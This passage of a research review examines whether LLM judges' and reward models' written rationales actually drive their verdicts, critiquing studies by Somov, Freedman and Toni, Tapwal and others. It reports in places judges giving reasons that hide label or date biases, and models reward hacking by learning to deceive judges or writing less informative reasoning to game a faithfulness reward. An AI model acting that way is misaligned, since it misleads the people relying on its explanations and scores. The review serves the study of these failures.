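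*Agentic Critical Training* (2026) treats resistance to such edits as a success. It inserted a plausible but wrong rationale before a model chose between two actions. The original model followed the rationale in 81.75% of 400 cases, and a model trained to compare good and bad actions followed it in 28.25%. Somov and colleagues would instead count this drop as a loss of faithfulness. Such edits are a fair test of whether the text has an effect, but a poor test of whether it normally carries the response's effect on the score, because the judge would rarely write such a rubric itself.

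If models ignored edits mainly because the edits contradicted the input, they should follow corrections more readily, since corrections agree with the input. Somov and colleagues found the opposite for most models and tasks. But they made corrections only on examples where the model had got the structure wrong, and these were probably harder than the examples used for the other edits. A correction also contradicts the model's own reading of the input and may change several items at once.

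The researchers also tried telling the models that someone might have edited the structure and that it should take priority over the input. In the strongest version, they called the structure "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH". They describe the benefits as limited, and the two models they discuss most each improved on one dataset and got worse on the other. In Qwen-3 8B, the share of cases that matched both times rose from 0.52 to 0.63 on RiceChem but fell from 0.31 to 0.21 on AVeriTeC. In Llama-3.1 8B, it fell from 0.27 to 0.17 on RiceChem and rose from 0.26 to 0.35 on AVeriTeC.

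Three larger models improved much more on AVeriTeC, from 0.46 to 0.65 for Qwen-3 14B, from 0.50 to 0.76 for Qwen-3 32B and from 0.59 to 0.75 for Llama-3.1 70B. Many of their earlier failures may have been reasonable responses to an unexplained contradiction. The 235-billion-parameter model's score fell to 0.01, but its accuracy also fell to zero, far worse than guessing on a task with two possible answers. The researchers' software probably couldn't read most of its answers.

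*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) tested a rubric edit that doesn't contradict the response, reversing the direction of the number scale. A judge that follows the rubric's meaning should reverse its scores to express the same opinion. All seven judges tested departed from this to some degree, even after accounting for variation between repeated tests. Averaging the scores from both scale directions reduced the problem. The rubric was part of the prompt, so the experiment shows how judges use instructions, not reasons they have written.

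### Letting a tool calculate the answer

Somov and colleagues also had eight of the models pass their structure to a tool, which calculated the answer. On RiceChem, each model copied its list of true and false items into the tool call, and the tool counted the true ones. The gap fell below 0.03 in most combinations of model and task. On RiceChem it was still 0.26 for Gemma-2 2B and 0.18 for Falcon-3 3B, which had trouble producing correct tool calls. The size of the improvement on AVeriTeC is uncertain because the paper gives Qwen-3 8B's gap without the tool as 0.63 in one place and 0.41 in another.

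The researchers generally take the smaller gap as evidence that the models had struggled with the calculation, but for CRUXEval they take it as evidence that the models had bypassed the trace. The tool removes both problems at once, so its success can't show which one was responsible.

With the tool, mediation holds largely by construction, as in reward models with fixed attribute heads, because the answer depends only on what the model passes to the tool. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether the model copies the structure correctly. The design is still useful for a judge, since a user who changes a rubric item can expect the score to change accordingly.

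Forcing the verdict to go through the checklist made it easier to explain but not more accurate. On RiceChem, average accuracy was 0.28 without the tool and 0.29 with it. On AVeriTeC, the eleven models with complete results averaged 0.82 when they answered directly, 0.61 when they filled in the checklist first, and 0.52 with the tool.

Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, had mixed results. In each pair, the better answer followed the edited structure and the worse one kept the original answer. For Qwen-3 8B on RiceChem, the share of cases that matched both before and after the edit rose from 0.52 to 0.73, but agreement before the edit also rose, from 0.63 to 0.86. The gap grew slightly, from 0.11 to 0.13, which suggests that the model had mainly become better at counting. On AVeriTeC, accuracy rose from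 0.63 to 0.92, while the share that matched both times fell from 0.31 to 0.29.

### Why the front-door criterion doesn't fit

Somov and colleagues base their test on Pearl's *front-door criterion*, which gives conditions under which researchers can use a mediator M to estimate the effect of X on Y from observational data, even when an unmeasured variable confounds X and Y. One condition is that X affects Y only through M.

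In these experiments, the model predicts its answer from both the input and the structure, so the input can affect the answer directly. The experiments test whether it does, and the criterion assumes the result of that test. The experiments don't need the criterion anyway, because the researchers set the structure themselves.

Their edits measure the rubric's effect on the grade with the student's answer held fixed, which is only part of an indirect effect. To measure how much of the difference between two students' grades passes through the rubric, they would have to give the model one student's answer with the rubric the model filled in for the other.

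### Reasons given after the choice

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) compares the reason a model gives with a reason inferred from its choices. Models chose between two drugs, policies or software products, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. They gave their choice and then the attribute they said mattered most, as in "A. Safety". The study covered four model families, each with and without extended reasoning.

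For each model and topic, Freedman and Toni fitted a logistic regression to the choices on 400 problems:

log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + Σ β_f d_f

Here d_f is A's advantage on attribute f, from −2 to 2, and β_f is the attribute's estimated weight. The inferred driver is the attribute whose term β_f d_f most favors the predicted choice. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.5 and safety a weight of 1. If A is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety, their terms are 1.5 and 2, so safety is the driver despite its lower weight.

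On 100 new problems, the regression predicted 80.4% of the models' choices, compared with 69.2% for a rule that weighted all attributes equally. The attribute a model named matched the inferred driver in 61.0% of cases, compared with the 25% expected from picking one of the four attributes at random.

The other 39% were not all false explanations, because the driver is itself an estimate. Two alternative regression models gave a different driver from the main one in about 4% and 7% of cases. Mismatches between the named attribute and the driver were also more common when attributes nearly tied, occurring in 42.0% of cases where the top two terms were closest and 11.0% where they were furthest apart.

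Freedman and Toni's method also lowers the 61.0% match rate. They took the driver from the choice the regression predicted, but the model made the other choice in 19.6% of cases. In those cases, the driver favors the option the model rejected, while the model would normally name an attribute that favors the option it chose. We should therefore expect a match rate of at most about 80%. If all the matches came from correctly predicted choices, the named attribute was the driver in about 76% of those choices.

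An *occlusion* check, which hides one attribute at a time, gives more direct evidence. In three settings, Freedman and Toni found 314 cases where the named attribute differed from the driver, which this time they calculated for the choice the model actually made.

| Change to the problem | Choices that changed, inferred driver | Choices that changed, named attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the attribute | 59.2% | 36.0% |
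| Set it to "medium" for both options | 59.6% | 30.6% |

The inferred driver mattered more than the stated reason in these cases, but the stated reason may have mattered too. Some choices would have changed even if nothing had been removed, since the models often chose differently when given the same problem again or in a different layout. Like the experiments in *Walk the Talk?*, the result is causal evidence about attributes of the input. It doesn't show that naming an attribute affects the choice, because the model wrote its choice before it named the attribute.

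Extended reasoning might let the attribute affect the choice, because the model can consider its reasons before choosing. Across the three topics, the match rate in the two GPT-5 models and Qwen3-14B averaged 70% with extended reasoning and 59% without it. In Ministral-3-14B, it fell from 56% to 44% with extended reasoning. A higher match rate might mean that the reasoning guided the choice, or only that it helped the model describe the choice afterwards.

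In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) also asked for the verdict before the reason. They attached invented dates to pairs of answers, then swapped the dates. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it was labeled 2025 instead of 1950, yet its reasons never mentioned the date. Two of the six judges often mentioned the date on those questions. One of them, Qwen3-235B, mentioned it in 57% of its reasons, and its verdicts still shifted by 32 points. On creative writing, it mentioned the date in only 5% of its reasons, and its verdicts shifted by a similar 29 points.

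### Changing the labels while the texts stay fixed

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested five open models with seven to nine billion parameters as judges of summaries. In most experiments, the two summaries being compared were paraphrases by the same language model. The researchers labeled one as a language model's work and the other as an older summarization method's, swapped the labels, replaced them with meaningless badges, or left them out.

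With a simple prompt and the original labels, the reported share of movement in verdicts towards the summary that the labels favored was 1.00. With swapped labels, it was about zero. This suggests that adding any labels pushed verdicts towards the same summary, because swapping them should have moved verdicts the other way if the judges had responded to what the labels meant. A share of 1.00 also doesn't show how large the movement was, since it could come from a single changed verdict.

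Revealing the original labels after a verdict changed 76% to 85% of verdicts with the simple prompt. But the judges may have treated the correction as a hint that their first verdict was wrong. Repeating the swapped labels instead of correcting them would test this.

The explanations changed even when the verdict stayed the same. On a scale from 0 for identical explanations to 1 for opposite ones, the average change was between 0.75 and 0.81. These figures are hard to accept at face value because, by the paper's formula, they imply cosine similarities of −0.5 to −0.62 between the explanations' embeddings. Two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries would rarely be so opposed. When the researchers lengthened one summary, the reported changes were a more plausible 0.08 to 0.28.

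The most resistant judges first wrote notes with quotations, then scored the summaries from the notes, and only then gave a verdict. For them, lengthening a summary shifted at most 2% of verdicts towards it, compared with 4% to 11% for judges with the simple prompt. This is consistent with the notes having mediated the summaries' effect on the verdicts. But these judges also declared a tie in 82% to 94% of comparisons without labels, while judges with the simple prompt almost never did. A strong tendency to declare ties could reduce the shift by itself. The printed prompt also kept both summaries in the judge's context, so it did not force the judge to rely on its notes.

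A prompt that listed the criteria did worse than the simple one, with shifts of 9% to 14%. The printed prompt requires the verdict before the explanation, although the paper describes these judges as reasoning through the criteria before deciding.

### A definition that a mediating rationale would fail

Tapwal and colleagues define a faithful explanation by the condition

P(r | X, e) = P(r | X)

where r is the ranking, X is the evidence in the texts and e is the explanation. Once the evidence is known, the explanation should not change the probability of the ranking.

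A rationale that helps cause the verdict would usually violate this definition of faithfulness. Suppose a judge compares the two answers about autumn leaves many times. In half the runs, it writes that the long answer is accurate and then prefers that answer 90% of the time. In the other half, it writes that the long answer invents a hormone and then prefers it only 10% of the time. The long answer wins 50% of the time overall but 90% of the time after the first rationale, so the explanation counts as unfaithful. A judge that ignored its own text and chose at random would count as faithful, because the long answer would win 50% of the time after either rationale.

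The definition is also uninformative about judges that always give the same output for the same input. For these judges, both probabilities are equal, either 0 or 1, so every such judge passes, whatever it writes. Tapwal and colleagues ran their judges at temperature 0, which is meant to produce this behavior.

Under a causal definition, the explanation would affect the ranking if replacing e₁ with e₂ changed the ranking's distribution, so that P(r | X, do(e = e₁)) differed from P(r | X, do(e = e₂)).

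The researchers say their condition is hard to verify, so they test *cue invariance* instead, which requires that irrelevant labels change neither the verdict nor the explanation. This is a sensible requirement for a judge, but it differs from faithfulness. A judge could ignore every label and still give reasons that played no part in its verdict. If a label did sway the verdict and the judge reported this, its explanation would be accurate even though the verdict was biased.

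### Evidence from reasoning reward models

Yuan and colleagues come closest to a mediation test on a reasoning reward model. Their model, LatentGRM, replaces the written evaluation with a sequence of vectors about one-ninth as long. Each vector is a weighted mixture of word embeddings, and the model produces them one at a time before its verdict, as it would words.

For 398 pairs of responses, another language model changed one criterion in the rubric to favor a chosen response. This shifted LatentGRM's preference towards that response by 4.58 log-odds, multiplying the odds by about 98. The researchers then restored the original rubric in the prompt but inserted the vectors LatentGRM had produced under the edited one. This shifted the preference by 2.75 log-odds, multiplying the odds by about 16.

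The 2.75 is a natural indirect effect and makes up 60% of the total effect, although the opposite swap could give a different share. The result is good evidence that a reward model's intermediate steps can carry much of a criterion's effect, but the researchers changed the rubric, not the responses. The vectors are also not readable text. A separate model can turn them into a written evaluation, but that evaluation does not affect the verdict.

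Other studies of generative reward models compare written reasons with reference reasons. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) measured how often the rationale for a correct verdict missed the main reason for it. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, the specialized reward model RRM-32B was right 74.7% of the time, but its rationale missed the main reason in 59.0% of those correct verdicts. Qwen3-14B was almost as accurate, at 74.1%, and missed the main reason in 40.0% of its correct verdicts. When the researchers used each model to train another language model, the trained model's quality collapsed with RRM-32B and kept improving with Qwen3-14B.

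A mismatch with the reference doesn't show that the rationale had no effect. In one example, a judge preferred a sympathetic reply to someone whose presentation had gone badly. It cited the reply's bulleted list, while the reference reason was empathy. If the bullets did decide the verdict, the rationale was accurate even though the reason was bad. Adding bullets to the other reply, or replacing the rationale, would test that. Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference reasons and judged the matches, which may explain why it had the lowest mismatch rate, at 5.6%.

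Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compared judges' reasons with those of human experts. In one example, OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the better set of advertisements, but o3 gave three of the experts' four reasons and o3-mini gave none. Even the best models matched only about 40% of the experts' reasons. In a model trained to give both the right verdict and the right reasons, this figure rose from 25% to 37%. The judges listed their reasons before the verdict, so the reasons could have affected it, but the study measured only agreement with the experts.

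A judge's reasoning also affects the models trained on its scores. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), training with judges that didn't reason easily led to reward hacking. Models trained with reasoning judges scored well with the stronger judge that had supplied the training labels, partly by learning to write answers that deceive judges.

### How far the results carry over

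Like a general judge, a generative reward model can bypass its own text, but it may do so at a quite different rate. Somov and colleagues turned off the Qwen models' built-in reasoning, while many generative reward models are trained to reason at length. The tasks in that study also have a fixed rule for turning the structure into an answer, whereas a reward model usually weighs criteria by an unwritten rule, so an edited rationale has no single correct result.

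Training could also weaken the rationale's effect on the verdict. Most developers reward a generative reward model only for a correct verdict, whatever it writes beforehand. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way, the share of its correct verdicts that came with a poor rationale rose from 40.0% to 46.9% on HelpSteer3. It was 29.2% when they also rewarded good rationales. In an eight-billion-parameter model, the share barely changed with verdict-only training, from 45.8% to 44.6%. These figures don't show whether training changed the rationale's effect on the verdict.

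Researchers could measure that effect with the four-run design. The reward model would write one rationale for an original response and another for a rewritten version, and researchers would swap the two. This needs no fixed scoring rule, and averaging over many rationales would give an interventional effect. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies when a model should intervene or stay silent, adds a useful control by comparing complete reasoning with neutral filler. This helps because a model may depend on having some text in the usual place, whatever the text says.

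Using such a test as a training target is riskier. *CRoS* (2026) examined models rewarded for changing their answers when researchers removed part of their reasoning. The models learned to write shorter, less informative reasoning, so their answers were closer to guesses and more likely to change. Under two rewards of this kind, the written reasoning explicitly reached the final answer only 27% and 30% of the time, compared with 74% under the paper's own method, which scrambles the reasoning instead of removing part of it.
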